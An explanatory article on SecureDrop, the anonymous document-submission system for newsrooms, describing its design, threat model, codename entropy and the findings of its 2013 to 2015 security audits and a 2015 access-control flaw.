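# SecureDrop: how it works, what its security audits found, and how it has developed

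## How SecureDrop passes a document from a source to a journalist

SecureDrop is free, open-source software that lets a news organisation receive documents and messages from anonymous sources and reply to them. The programmer Aaron Swartz developed the web application in 2012 under the name DeadDrop. The investigative journalist Kevin Poulsen managed the project, and James Dolan designed the security environment around the application. *The New Yorker* launched the first installation, Strongbox, in May 2013. That October, Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), a US non-profit, took over development and renamed the software SecureDrop. Dozens of news organisations now use it, including ProPublica and *The New York Times*, according to SecureDrop's documentation (2026).

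To convict a leaker, the US government used to need a journalist's testimony, which journalists regularly refused to give, even at the risk of jail. Prosecutors can now get evidence from phone and email companies instead, without the journalist knowing. The government secretly subpoenaed the records of twenty Associated Press phone lines, and obtained a warrant for the Gmail account of the Fox News reporter James Rosen without his knowledge. It prosecuted the alleged sources in both cases. According to Columbia Journalism School's *Guide to SecureDrop*, pervasive digital surveillance had made a reporter's refusal to testify "effectively moot".

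SecureDrop is meant to make a journalist's refusal to name a source effective again. It lets sources and journalists communicate without going through phone or email companies, and it keeps the newsroom from learning who the source is. A court can order the newsroom to hand over what it has, but that won't include an identity the newsroom never learned. Sources can still give away their identity by signing a message or sending a document that only a few people had.

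### The tools underneath

Most of SecureDrop's properties come from older tools. One is Tor, a network of relays, which are computers that pass traffic along for other people. Tor Browser wraps each request in layers of encryption and sends it through several relays, each of which can remove only its own layer. The first relay has the visitor's network address and the last has the destination, but neither has both.

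An onion service has no public network address of its own, unlike an ordinary website visited through Tor. The visitor and the server each build a path into Tor, and the two paths meet at a relay, so neither side gets the other's network address. The traffic stays encrypted all the way from browser to server. The site's name, 56 characters followed by ".onion", encodes a public key, and only someone with the matching private key can answer at that address.

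Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and in practice nobody can work out the private key from the public one. Each newsroom has a pair called the submission key. Anyone can download the public key from the newsroom's server, while the private key stays on an air-gapped computer, which never joins any network and receives data only on physical media.

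### From the source's browser to the server

A source starts from the newsroom's landing page, an ordinary web page that gives the onion address of the Source Interface, the site for submissions. This is a weak spot because ordinary web traffic leaves traces. The SecureDrop developers' list of possible attacks includes an observer who matches a lookup of the landing page with later Tor activity. The developers advise sources to do their research in Tor Browser, away from home and work, ideally in a café they do not normally visit. For disclosures about a government, they suggest a new computer bought with cash.

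Someone watching the café's network can tell that a person there is using Tor and can block it, but cannot read the traffic or see where it goes. The sizes of the requests might in principle reveal an upload to SecureDrop, but according to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, research suggests that uploads are very difficult for a local observer to detect this way.

The Source Interface has no field for a name, an email address or a username. On a first visit, the server generates and displays a codename of seven random words, which becomes the source's only login. A banner recommends turning off JavaScript, the code that web pages run inside a browser, because an attacker could exploit it. The source then submits a message, a file of up to 500 megabytes, or both.

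The file travels encrypted to the Application Server, the newsroom's machine that runs the site. The connection's encryption ends there, so the server briefly holds the document in readable form. The software then encrypts the document with the public submission key and writes only the encrypted version to disk. The server cannot decrypt that version, though a readable copy may remain in its memory for up to 24 hours.

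The server does not record the source's network address, browser type or operating system. It keeps the date and time of the source's latest submission and overwrites the previous entry, so it holds no timeline of the exchange. At this stage the journalist can see that an encrypted item has arrived, when it arrived and roughly how large it is.

### From the server to the offline computer

According to SecureDrop's *Migration overview*, the project had by late 2026 moved the newsroom's side of the system completely to the SecureDrop Workstation, a laptop that does the work of two computers, and will end support for the older arrangement by the end of 2027. Both arrangements use the same servers and firewall. The older one is still easier to understand because each job has its own machine, and it is the one the early auditors examined.

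In that design, the journalist starts a laptop from a USB stick carrying Tails, an operating system that sends its traffic through Tor and leaves few traces on the computer. The journalist then logs in to the Journalist Interface, a second onion site on the Application Server, and downloads the submission, which is still encrypted. This laptop doesn't have the key to decrypt it. Someone monitoring the newsroom's network can tell that somebody is using Tor.

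The journalist copies the file to a USB stick or DVD and carries it to the Secure Viewing Station, the air-gapped laptop. An administrator created the submission key on this machine during installation, and the private half never leaves it except in offline backups. SecureDrop's *Glossary* for the older design advises removing the laptop's hard drive and its wireless and Bluetooth cards. The journalist can read the document for the first time on this laptop. They can also strip out hidden data such as an author's name, print the document, or copy it to another encrypted USB stick for use elsewhere. The Guardian's *When security matters* describes a set-up that typically has three machines, counting the journalist's everyday computer.

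Journalists carry files by hand to the Secure Viewing Station, an offline laptop, because newsrooms have to open files from strangers and some will contain malware. On that laptop, malware has no network connection for sending data out. But a malicious file that takes over the laptop can reach the private key and often documents from several sources. Data can still escape on the USB sticks used to carry files away, or when a journalist scans a QR code on the screen with a phone. And since an offline computer cannot update itself, newsrooms may leave known flaws in place for a long time.

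### The reply and the source's return

Kunal Mehta, writing for the SecureDrop team in October 2023, described how replies work. When a new source gets a codename, the server generates a key pair for that source and protects the secret key with the codename. The journalist types a reply into the Journalist Interface. The server encrypts it to both the source's key and the newsroom's, the latter so that journalists can later read what they sent.

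SecureDrop has no way to notify the source of a reply, so the source must return through Tor Browser and enter their codename. The server checks the codename, uses it to unlock the secret key, and then decrypts and displays any waiting replies. The server handles the codename and replies in readable form during the visit, but someone who copies its disk afterward cannot read either.

The developers ask sources to delete each reply after reading it. Someone who later obtains the codename then cannot read the deleted replies, and the login page does not display earlier submissions. They can still prove that the source visited the site and write to the journalist in the source's name.

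### The codename

Seven words are enough because a machine picks them at random. Mehta calls the codename a Diceware passphrase, after a method in which five throws of a die select each word from a list of 6⁵, or 7,776. Every added word multiplies the number of possible passphrases by 7,776, as The Intercept (2015) explained in a guide to the method. The usual measure of such uncertainty is the bit of entropy, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A word from a list of this size contributes log₂ 7,776, or about 12.925 bits, so a codename has

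7 × log₂ 7,776 ≈ 90.5 bits.

That is about 1.7 × 10²⁷ possible codenames. An attacker who could test a trillion every second would need about 27 million years on average to find the right one. A list of 7,300 words would still give 89.8 bits, so the exact length of the list hardly matters. The 2013 software used a weaker scheme.

The server stores a hash of the codename instead of the codename itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. SecureDrop uses scrypt, which its designer made deliberately slow and memory-intensive to limit how many guesses an attacker can make. Before hashing the codename, the software adds a salt, a random value that makes precomputed tables of hashes useless.

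An attacker with a copy of the disk could ignore the hash and attack the source's encrypted secret key instead, which is less well protected against guessing. Neal Walfield, a developer of Sequoia, the encryption library that SecureDrop was then adopting, told Mehta that the key format's method of slowing down guesses was no longer a great one. Walfield did not think this mattered in practice, because the codename has so much entropy. At 90 bits, it would be impractical to guess even if each guess were fast.

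Journalists see a two-word pseudonym generated by the server, not the source's codename. The codename is all a source needs to log in, so it shouldn't appear in a shared newsroom inbox. Random names also prevent sources from choosing a username that identifies them. A confused source could still paste the codename into a message, so the developers added a filter that blocks a first message containing it. SecureDrop's *Upgrade from 2.4.0 to 2.4.1* includes a fix to that filter.

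A source who loses the codename loses access to the account. SecureDrop has no reset function and probably could not offer one, because the newsroom has no email address for the source and no way to tell the real source from an impostor. A reset would not recover old replies either, because only the codename unlocks the key that decrypts them. The source has to start again under a new codename and persuade the journalist that they are the same person. The developers therefore recommend memorising the codename, keeping a written copy somewhere safe until it is memorised, and then destroying the copy.

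### Guarding the servers

The Application Server is the only machine that strangers can reach, and it has several layers of protection. A dedicated hardware firewall separates both SecureDrop servers from the rest of the newsroom's network, so a break-in on one side does not lead straight to the other. The firewall does not need to admit connections from outside, because an onion service reaches its visitors through connections that the server opens into Tor. Each server also runs its own software firewall in case the hardware one fails.

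The Monitor Server runs OSSEC, an intrusion-detection program that watches the Application Server for unexpected file changes and other signs of a break-in, and emails encrypted alerts to the administrators. It does not publish anything or store submissions. Because it relies on information from the Application Server, an attacker who takes over the right account there can feed it false information. An attacker with full administrative access to the Application Server can also go on to attack the Monitor Server.

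Journalists go through more security checks than sources do. Anyone with Tor Browser can open the Source Interface, but the Journalist Interface is an authenticated onion service. Its address does not resolve without a secret key on the visitor's computer, according to *SecureDrop Workstation* (2021), the developers' slides for the free-software conference LibrePlanet. An outsider who learns the address therefore cannot load or attack the login page. Journalists who have the key then log in with a long passphrase and a two-factor code, a short number from a phone app or hardware token. In the newest edition of SecureDrop's *Glossary*, an Admin Interface and a connection point for the new workstation's software have replaced the Journalist Interface, and both require the same kind of key.

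A thief who gets past all of these protections with a journalist's credentials can download submissions but not decrypt them. The thief can also message sources while posing as the journalist, which may be more dangerous because a source who trusts the journalist might reveal where they work if asked.

### The principles behind the layout

SecureDrop is designed first of all to collect little information, because nobody can seize or subpoena a record that does not exist. The server still keeps Tor logs, with the sensitive details removed, and access logs for the journalists' site. The developers urge newsrooms to delete old submissions regularly.

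The other rules limit the damage when something fails. The private key stays offline, so a break-in at the server does not expose the archive. Separate machines receive, monitor and open the files, so an attacker must break into more than one. The protections also overlap, which security engineers call defence in depth. The servers run a hardened version of the Linux kernel, confine each program to the files it needs, and install security updates every night.

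FPF also requires the newsroom to own the hardware and keep it on its premises, citing legal reasons. The SecureDrop developers point out that if an outside company ran one server for many newsrooms, a government could serve a legal order on that company and the newsrooms might never hear of it. When the server is in the newsroom's own building, the order has to go to the newsroom, which has a reason to fight it. The recommended equipment costs $2,200 to $2,400, and the newsroom also needs an administrator who knows Linux and at least a day of training for its staff.

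### The official threat model

A threat model describes what a system protects, against whom, and on what assumptions. SecureDrop's threat model still has a heading for version 0.3, an early release, and most of it is unchanged in the July 2026 documentation. Its list of adversaries ranges from a dedicated individual, through internet providers and large corporations, to nation states with unpublished software flaws and hardware implants, and it has a separate entry for user error.

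SecureDrop's security depends on demanding assumptions. The source must have a clean computer and a genuine copy of Tor Browser or Tails, and must have reached the genuine site. Journalists and administrators must follow the guidelines, and their computers and the servers must be free of malware. The Secure Viewing Station must be offline. The organisation must want to protect its sources and be willing to resist requests to unmask them. The encryption, Tor, Tails and the Linux system on the servers must also work.

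Taken strictly, the assumption that the servers are uncompromised excludes the most interesting case, an attack in which they are compromised. But in the more useful half of the document, the developers describe what an attacker gains when each assumption fails.

| What the attacker has | What it yields | What stays protected |
|---|---|---|
| The Application Server's disk | Encrypted files, hashed codenames, each source's locked key, the time of each source's latest submission | The contents of submissions and replies |
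| Control of the Application Server while it runs | New submissions, codenames as sources log in, messages in both directions | Older submissions |
| A journalist's complete login | Encrypted downloads, the power to delete them and to write to sources | The contents of submissions |
| The Secure Viewing Station, switched off | Nothing, if its disk encryption holds | The private key and all documents |
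| The Secure Viewing Station, running and unlocked | The private key and any documents stored there | Files that are still only on the server |
| A source's codename | Undeleted replies, the power to write as the source | What the source submitted |

An administrator's equipment needs as much protection as the servers. A thief who has the administrator's unlocked Tails USB stick, password database and two-factor device can log in to both servers, which is the case described in the second row of the table.

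SecureDrop's developers do not claim that it can stop every attacker. An adversary who can watch traffic across the whole internet may be able to link a source to a particular newsroom's server, or to a particular journalist, by matching what enters Tor with what leaves it. The same adversary could compare lists of who has read about SecureDrop and who has used Tor. Anyone can flood a server with junk uploads or submit forgeries. The threat model excludes legal and political threats against a source or a newsroom, on the grounds that no technical measure can address them.

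### Who can read a new submission

The main limit of the design is that the server encrypts a document only after it has arrived. Whoever controls a running Application Server can therefore read each new submission before it is encrypted. They can also capture codenames as sources log in and use them to decrypt those sources' stored replies. They cannot read submissions from before the break-in, apart from whatever is still in memory, because the private key was never on the machine.

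A source can avoid this by encrypting the document on their own computer with the newsroom's public key before uploading it. SecureDrop accepts such files as they are. Mehta's impression was that sources rarely do this, which is unsurprising because it takes a separate program and some skill, and the people who most need the protection may have neither. The web page cannot encrypt the document for them if they follow the advice to turn off JavaScript, because it would need JavaScript to do so.

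So the rule about owning the hardware matters for more than legal reasons. The newsroom has to trust the server's location because submissions are readable on the server when they arrive. Berra, Linker and colleagues (2026) write in *The SecureDrop Protocol* that on a rented cloud server, the lack of end-to-end encryption, in which only sender and recipient can read a message, would pose serious risks if someone coerced the provider. FPF plans to deploy the new protocol they describe, which adds this encryption. Until it does, a source who uploads an ordinary file is relying on the newsroom's server not being compromised at the time.

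## The University of Washington assessment of 2013

Kevin Poulsen, an editor at *Wired*, thought that if WikiLeaks could run a channel for anonymous documents, journalists should be able to run one too. He wanted it inside the newsroom, with no middleman, and asked Aaron Swartz to write the code. They built the system, called DeadDrop, in their spare time during 2012 and met only once to work on it in person, according to the Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project*. Swartz finished a first version that December. He killed himself a month later, aged 26, while facing federal charges for downloading academic articles in bulk. Poulsen took the project to *The New Yorker*, which has the same publisher as *Wired*, and the magazine launched it as Strongbox in May 2013.

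For some months nobody was really developing the code. Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) announced its takeover on 15 October and said it was hiring James Dolan to maintain the software and install it in newsrooms. By then, outside researchers had written a 26-page report on DeadDrop's weaknesses.

### Who tested what

Alexei Czeskis of the University of Washington led the group of eight, which included the Tor developer Jacob Appelbaum and the security expert Bruce Schneier. Czeskis, Mah and colleagues' *DeadDrop/StrongBox Security Assessment*, dated 11 August 2013, covers the code and documentation as of 4 June. The group studied the design, tried to install the system, read the source code and used DeadDrop as both source and journalist. They also examined Strongbox from the outside. They assumed that Tor and GPG, the encryption program that DeadDrop relies on, were secure.

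DeadDrop was laid out differently from today's SecureDrop. The Source Interface and the Journalist Interface ran on separate machines. Journalists connected through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link into an organisation's own network. Sources logged in with four random "codewords" instead of today's seven-word codename.

The researchers worked unpaid and said they worked independently of the developers and of anyone using the software, though Poulsen read a draft. Their report contradicts the Tow Center history, which says FPF commissioned the audit and hired the team. The dates also conflict with the history. The report was finished in August, and Trevor Timm, FPF's executive director, wrote in OpenNews' *SecureDrop, the Open-Source Submission Platform for Journalists and Whistleblowers* that FPF officially began managing the project in September.

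### Installing DeadDrop

After about 30 person-hours with the installation guide, the researchers still did not have a complete system. Some commands contained misspelt file names, and other steps required downloading packages onto machines that were never supposed to be connected to a network. The automatic set-up scripts relied on modules that the developers had apparently never completed. The team repaired what it could and got a version working that could accept and deliver submissions, but it lacked the VPN, the monitoring server and some of the hardening.

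Those missing parts were the defence in depth. If a newsroom's administrator had given up at the same point, its site would have looked fine to everyone using it but would have had fewer protections.

Czeskis and colleagues suspected that *The New Yorker* was in this position because Strongbox's web server still disclosed its version number, which the set-up scripts would have hidden. The evidence was weak, since they could see the system only from outside. If they were right, even expert help had not been enough, because Dolan had helped manage the installation.

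### What the attacks revealed

The source code came out better. The team looked for common web application flaws, including injection, in which an attacker hides commands to the server in ordinary input, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. It found none of these flaws, and no weak ciphers or short keys. This result deserves only moderate weight, because the code was one part of a broad review. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop Undergoes Second Security Audit* later stated that the first audit had not focused on finding vulnerabilities in the web application.

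None of the successful attacks required a break-in. In the first, the researchers posed as a careless source and submitted five files showing the US Declaration of Independence, which they chose as an anti-government manifesto. They then checked what a journalist could learn from each file's metadata, the hidden information that devices and programs add to it.

| File submitted | What the researchers recovered |
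|---|---|
| Smartphone photo of a screen | Location, phone type, date and time |
| The same photo converted to PDF | Operating system, date and time |
| The same photo pasted into a Word document | Author's name, operating system, location, phone type, date and time |
| Web page saved as a PDF | Author's name, operating system, date and time |
| Windows screenshot | Operating system |

All five files revealed something. Knowing that someone used Windows hardly narrows a search, but a name and GPS coordinates may be enough to identify them. The team did not know how real sources prepare their files, so the test does not measure how often sources expose themselves. It does show that DeadDrop passed on whatever information the files contained.

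Metadata can also help identify a source it doesn't name. If a file's metadata lists Bob as the author, and Bob gave that version only to Alice and Charlie, anyone who can question Bob can narrow the suspects to those two.

The researchers also found it easy to flood the newsroom with junk. A 17-line script soon filled the journalists' inbox, and the software had no way to delete submissions. Journalists had to carry each one to the Secure Viewing Station and decrypt it to find out whether it was junk. Because submissions came through Tor, the newsroom could not simply block the sender, and the researchers varied the size and timing of the junk to make filtering harder. In their own trial, they overlooked several important submissions among the spam. Very large uploads could also fill the server's disk, after which new uploads failed without showing an error to the source or the journalists.

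Some problems arose in ordinary use. The page did not reliably show when an upload had finished, and the researchers interrupted several of their own uploads by closing the browser too early. Journalists had to decrypt files by typing commands. The researchers feared that journalists would get tired of using the offline computer and open sensitive files at their desks, which would remove the main protection against malicious submissions.

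### The codeword calculation

DeadDrop picked each codeword from a list of about 129,000. Each word contributes log₂ 129,000 ≈ 17 bits of entropy, so four words give

4 × 17 = 68 bits,

or about 3 × 10²⁰ possible combinations. That sounds ample, and against someone typing guesses into the login page it is. The danger came from someone who had obtained the server's disk.

The disk held a hash of each source's codewords, made with SHA, a family of hash functions designed to run fast. That speed helps an attacker, who can hash one combination of codewords after another on their own machines until the result matches. Czeskis and colleagues estimated that $2.5 million of off-the-shelf equipment could search every combination in 10 weeks. Finding one particular source's codewords would take five weeks on average.

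Their example was a Bitcoin-mining machine rated at 50 billion hashes a second. Ten weeks is about 6 million seconds, so the search requires

(3 × 10²⁰) ÷ (6 × 10⁶) = 5 × 10¹³ guesses a second,

which is the output of a thousand such machines. "Off-the-shelf" was too generous, because the chips in Bitcoin miners perform one fixed calculation and cannot test codewords. An attacker would have needed to commission similar chips for the purpose. That is a serious obstacle for a company or a criminal, but probably not for a large intelligence agency.

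With a slow hash, each guess takes more computation. If it takes a thousand times as much, the same equipment needs 10,000 weeks, or about 190 years. The server computes the hash only once when a source logs in, so the source hardly notices the delay. The researchers recommended replacing SHA with scrypt, bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are all slow hashes.

A successful search would have let the attacker read the journalists' replies to the source, but not the submitted documents, which could be decrypted only with the newsroom's key. Even so, a journalist's questions may hint at who the source is.

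Lengthening the word list would have added bits but made codenames even harder to remember, because the list was already full of words that hardly anyone knows. Several of the researchers together could not remember one codename they received, "baguios dipnoans sadhu stink". They had to write it down, and a real source who did the same would be keeping evidence of contact with the newsroom. A shorter list of more familiar words, with more words in each codename, works better. Five words from the 7,776-word Diceware list would have given about 65 bits, slightly fewer than DeadDrop's four. The seven words used now allow about six million times as many combinations as the 2013 scheme.

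Czeskis and colleagues also noticed that the software could issue the same four codewords to two sources, which would let the second read the first one's correspondence. This bug was very unlikely to matter. Among n sources, the probability that any two share a set of codewords is roughly n² ÷ 2N, where N is the number of possible sets. With 68 bits per set, that comes to about 1 in 6 trillion for 10,000 sources at one newsroom. Sixty-eight bits are still too few to protect against a machine that tests 50 trillion combinations a second.

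### Nine weeks without a reply

The researchers could examine Strongbox only as outsiders, and they avoided experiments that might harm it. *The New Yorker* published Strongbox's onion address on a page without HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites from tampering. Someone controlling the connection could therefore have replaced the address with that of a fake site, and the security of the real server would not have protected a source who was sent there.

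The researchers also tested whether anyone was checking the Strongbox inbox. They submitted test documents that asked for a response, and a media contact told the Strongbox staff about the documents and asked for a reply. After more than nine weeks, the researchers had received no reply.

The documents also tested whether the magazine opened them on an air-gapped machine. Each would try to contact the researchers' servers if someone opened it on a computer with a network connection. Without a reply, the researchers could not tell whether the staff had opened the files correctly or had never opened them. This was a single newsroom in its first months, and the lack of a reply is not evidence about the code. It would have mattered a great deal to a source, because DeadDrop could not notify anyone of a reply and every return visit to check for one carried some risk.

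### "Technically decent" and "largely procedural"

Czeskis and colleagues called the core application "technically decent" and a step forward for anonymous communication, but they did not think it was ready for non-experts to use against nation states. Their reasons included the faulty documentation, the VPN, the leaking metadata and the lack of version numbers. They also warned that even a repaired DeadDrop would probably not protect a source from an adversary who could watch network traffic, seize machines at will and plant marked documents.

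Two months later, Schneier (2013), one of the eight assessors, described the problems more mildly in *SecureDrop*, calling them "largely procedural" and writing that Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) was working to fix them. FPF emphasised that the audit had found no critical flaws in the code, but accepted that usability problems count as security flaws when a user's mistake can expose information.

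These statements are compatible, but readers could easily take Schneier's too lightly. Although many of the problems concerned instructions and habits, the fast hash, the reliance on a VPN and the encryption of documents only after they reached the server were design choices. A procedural fault can also harm a source as much as a design flaw, for instance if the metadata in a Word file identifies them. The longer verdict is more useful to a newsroom because it specifies the users and adversaries for whom DeadDrop was not ready.

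### What FPF fixed and what proved hard

FPF accepted nearly all the recommendations and had acted on several by the October launch. It rewrote the installation instructions and repaired the set-up scripts. It switched to the Diceware word list, put more words in each codename, and replaced SHA with bcrypt (SecureDrop now uses scrypt). It also introduced version numbers, starting at 0.1. DeadDrop's code had never had any, so an administrator could easily have mistaken an urgent security fix for a minor correction.

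FPF also moved the journalists' site from the VPN to an onion service. A VPN exposes the network locations of both ends, so a government watching the journalists could have learned which machines to seize. An onion service makes the machines harder to find, although the researchers warned that unusual traffic might still reveal a server.

That autumn, volunteers at a hackathon in Swartz's memory helped with further changes. These changes combined the source and document servers into one machine, which simplified installation, and made it easier for journalists to delete files. Deleting files helps a newsroom clean up after a flood of junk but does not prevent another. Timm told OpenNews readers that such attacks were especially hard to counter when users are anonymous.

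The researchers expected metadata removal to be simple for many file formats, but it proved harder because SecureDrop accepts files of any type, as SecureDrop's *Working with Documents* confirms. Metadata can also help a journalist establish that a document is genuine, so removing it automatically might destroy evidence. The researchers had anticipated this problem and proposed showing sources the metadata and letting them decide, ideally before the file left their computer. In October 2013 FPF was still only warning sources to clean their files and recommending a tool to do so.

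The SecureDrop developers Robinson and Zhu (2015) described two difficulties with encryption before upload at the Real World Crypto conference. Sources need their own private key to read encrypted replies, and a key stored on a laptop is evidence against its owner. The developers proposed either encrypting the key with the codename and storing it on the server, or deriving it from the codename at each visit.

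The other difficulty was delivering the encryption program to the source. If it arrives as part of the web page, whoever controls the server can replace it with one that leaks the document, and the source is unlikely to notice. Robinson and Zhu gave this option a D. A separate desktop program got a B because it would be harder to attack but would leave traces on the source's computer. An extension made only for SecureDrop got a C, since Tor Browser was unlikely to include it by default and a source who installed it would stand out. They gave their only A to a general secure-messaging extension, which many people might have for innocent reasons.

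The same weakness affects the server's own code. In 2013, a source could not verify that a newsroom was running an unaltered copy of DeadDrop, or even DeadDrop at all. Czeskis and colleagues considered whether a government could seize the server, forbid the newsroom to speak about it and keep the site running to catch sources. They knew of no such order but saw no reason why one was impossible. They suggested that *The New Yorker* publish its code and print the matching hashes in the magazine, which would let readers detect tampering with the published copy but not with the running server. The version number that FPF added to every page does not prove what the server is running either, because whoever controls the server controls what the page displays. FPF has since worked on part of the problem with WEBCAT, which verifies the code that a website sends to the browser. FPF's *Introducing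 WEBCAT* describes such verification as a prerequisite for a redesigned SecureDrop.

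## The Cure53 and iSEC Partners tests, 2013 to 2015

The Washington researchers had worked as volunteers. When Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) took over the project in October 2013, it said that it would commission regular security audits itself. After the next test, it promised that a different team of experts would examine every major version before newsrooms installed it, and that FPF would publish the results. Commercial firms carried out three tests between December 2013 and June 2015. Between two of these tests, FPF made a repair in response to an audit and introduced the flaw that drew the most public attention in those years.

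### Cure53, December 2013

The German security firm Cure53 tested SecureDrop from 2 to 6 December 2013. *Pentest-Report SecureDrop 12.2013* (Heiderich, K. and Fäßler, 2013) describes a team of three, so they spent at most three person-weeks on the test. FPF gave the testers a running system and a powerful account on both servers. They tested partly with this access and the source code (a white-box test) and partly as outsiders without either (a black-box test). They also followed the installation manual and set up their own servers.

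Cure53 left out everything the Washington team had reported, whether or not FPF had fixed it. It also left out the documentation, the installation process and users' technical skill, where the Washington team had run into most of its trouble. So Cure53's good results are not evidence that those problems had gone away. The firm did search the web application more closely than the Washington team had.

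Heiderich and colleagues counted eleven weaknesses, but their report's index lists twelve, and its body describes thirteen because they gave two the same number. They rated all of them low or medium in severity.

Cure53 found that SecureDrop stored the source's codename in a cookie, a small piece of data that a website saves in the visitor's browser and gets back with every request. The server signed the cookie, so nobody could alter it unnoticed, but did not encrypt it, so anyone who obtained a copy could read the codename. The testers recovered an eight-word codename from one of their own cookies. Eight Diceware words have about 103 bits of entropy, which makes a codename hard to guess but does not protect it from an attacker who can read the cookie. Cure53 rated the weakness low, presumably because the attacker would first have to get hold of the cookie. The firm recommended either encrypting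 the cookie or keeping the session data on the server, with only an identifier in the browser.

Another weakness was that some pages of the Source Interface linked to ordinary websites. When a visitor clicks a link, the browser usually sends the next site the address of the page they came from, so the site's owner could learn that someone had just visited a particular newsroom's SecureDrop. Tor would still have hidden the visitor's network address, but an investigator could combine the visit with other clues. One of the affected pages explained how to turn off JavaScript, so careful sources were the most likely to click. Cure53 advised FPF to replace the links with plain-text addresses.

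The server's own firewall also placed no limits on outgoing connections. An attacker who could run code on the server could make it connect to their own machine and then control it from there. A connection made outside Tor would also reveal the server's real network address. Cure53 recommended allowing outgoing connections only from the accounts that needed them.

In another bug, certain characters in a journalist's reply crashed the source's page, and the source could no longer log in with that codename. Cure53 treated this as something a journalist might do on purpose, but the logged error suggests that a journalist could also have triggered it accidentally by typing an accented letter.

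Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) announced that version 0.2.1 fixed the reported weaknesses, and Cure53 had checked several of the fixes during the week of the test. ProPublica was the first US news organisation to launch that version, according to FPF's *ProPublica launches new version of SecureDrop*. ProPublica used HTTPS for its landing page, which *The New Yorker* had not done in 2013, and published its configuration for other newsrooms to copy.

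Cure53 disagreed with the project's advice that sources turn off JavaScript. Heiderich and colleagues wanted FPF to drop this advice and instead have the server send browsers a policy that blocks injected scripts and stops them from sending data elsewhere. The project still advises sources to turn JavaScript off.

### Rogue journalists and recognisable uploads

SecureDrop's threat model assumes that journalists follow the guidelines, but Cure53 also considered one who goes rogue or takes a bribe. Such a journalist could use the messaging system to coax a source into revealing their identity, or offer an encryption key for download that was also a malicious PDF. The testers wanted the site to warn sources not to follow a journalist's instructions blindly.

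Cure53 also warned about traffic analysis, which means drawing conclusions from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. If investigators know the exact size of a leaked document and can watch a suspect's connection, an upload of about that size is evidence against the suspect. The site's unchanging pages also had recognisable sizes. Cure53 suggested adding random padding to both pages and uploads. It did not count any of these attacks as findings, because they were theoretical, hard to demonstrate or dependent on human error.

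Heiderich and colleagues thought that getting less technical people to use SecureDrop without revealing their identities had replaced technical problems as its greatest challenge. This was expert opinion, as they had not tested any such people, but it fits the Washington team's experience of installing and using the software.

### iSEC Partners, June 2014, and version 0.3

iSEC Partners, a security firm now part of NCC Group, did the next test with support from the Open Technology Fund, which pays for work on internet freedom. Leon (2015) wrote in *iSEC reviews SecureDrop* that the two earlier tests had covered "most of the low-hanging fruits". FPF asked the firm to look beyond the web application at everything it ran on, and iSEC concentrated on changes since version 0.2.

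According to Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), iSEC found no critical vulnerabilities and two of high severity, one of them in another project's software. All were difficult to exploit, and most required another, unknown flaw. FPF listed ten issues. One was a configuration error that interfered with installing security patches. An attacker could also bypass the add-on that asked journalists for a two-factor code, and there was no password behind it. The firewall still let the server exchange certain kinds of traffic with any machine on the internet. Two sources could still receive the same codename, a bug the Washington team had noticed a year earlier.

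The hardest issue concerned memory. iSEC demonstrated that pieces of a submission could stay readable in the server's memory for hours after the software had encrypted it. The testers first blamed Python, the language of the web application, which does not let programmers control when memory is freed. FPF built a test system that could search a server's entire memory for traces of a submission, and then spent more than a month trying to get rid of them:

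- It replaced the part of the application that handled incoming data with a version that overwrote its own memory. Fewer copies remained, but some did.
- It started a new Python process for every request and had the operating system wipe the memory when the process ended. The web server, a separate program, still held copies.
- It restarted the web server at intervals. This cleared the memory but also cut off uploads, which can take a long time over Tor.

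FPF concluded that a complete solution would mean rewriting the application in a language such as C, which gives programmers full control over memory. It settled for rebooting the servers every 24 hours, which it called a "kludge", so a readable copy can still last for up to a day. FPF counted all ten issues as resolved, but this one is better described as reduced.

iSEC finished by mid-July 2014, but FPF did not announce version 0.3, which contained the repairs, until March 2015, together with the audit. FPF spent part of that time rebuilding the installation process. Administrators had set up version 0.2 largely by hand, with many opportunities for mistakes, and each newsroom's separate installation added to FPF's support work. Version 0.3 used Ansible, a tool that configures machines from written instructions, so developers could set up test systems the same way newsrooms set up real ones.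 *The Globe and Mail* in Toronto and Gawker Media had installed it in February, and their feedback led to the minor fixes in 0.3.1. By then at least seventeen news organisations were using SecureDrop, according to *New version of SecureDrop* (Timm, 2015).

The way servers received updates changed even more. A server running 0.2.1 automatically received security fixes for Linux and Tor, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) had no way to send it a new version of SecureDrop or of the monitoring software. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. FPF's *SecureDrop and the OpenSSL vulnerability* warned that every properly configured SecureDrop was affected and invited newsrooms to work with James Dolan to apply the fix. That approach could not have lasted as more newsrooms installed SecureDrop. From 0.3 on, the servers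 fetched SecureDrop's own updates from FPF.

FPF also began distributing a Linux kernel hardened with grsecurity, a set of protections that make memory flaws harder to exploit. It had previously recommended that administrators build this kernel themselves, but few had. Automatic delivery gave every newsroom these protections, but it also required them to trust FPF's update system, since someone who took control of it could try to send them all malicious code.

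### The flaw of 1 April 2015

On 1 April 2015, an anonymous group calling itself the Elliptic TAO Team disclosed a flaw in version 0.3 on Bugtraq, a public mailing list for security problems, without first telling FPF. The page for adding users to the Journalist Interface did not check that the user was an administrator, so anyone who could reach it could create an administrator's account. In *SECUREDROP >= 0.3*, the Elliptic TAO Team (2015) claimed to be an intelligence unit of a sovereign state and called the flaw a backdoor that FPF had planted.

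The group's technical evidence was the missing check, a common programming mistake that does not show intent. The history of the code points to an accident. To fix the two-factor problem from the 2014 audit, FPF first looked for a replacement add-on, because it wanted to limit the amount of unaudited code. It found nothing suitable, so it wrote a new login system. The Elliptic TAO Team dated the flaw to 29 July 2014, about two weeks after iSEC finished. Crikey, an Australian news site, also reported that the flaw came from a change that was made in response to an audit but was not itself audited before release.

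SecureDrop's lead developer confirmed the flaw but said publicly that it was less extensive than the group claimed. An attacker would first have needed the secret key that opens the Journalist Interface. Even then, they could have written to sources but not decrypted their submissions. FPF sent out a fix automatically within 24 hours, which it could not have done under version 0.2.

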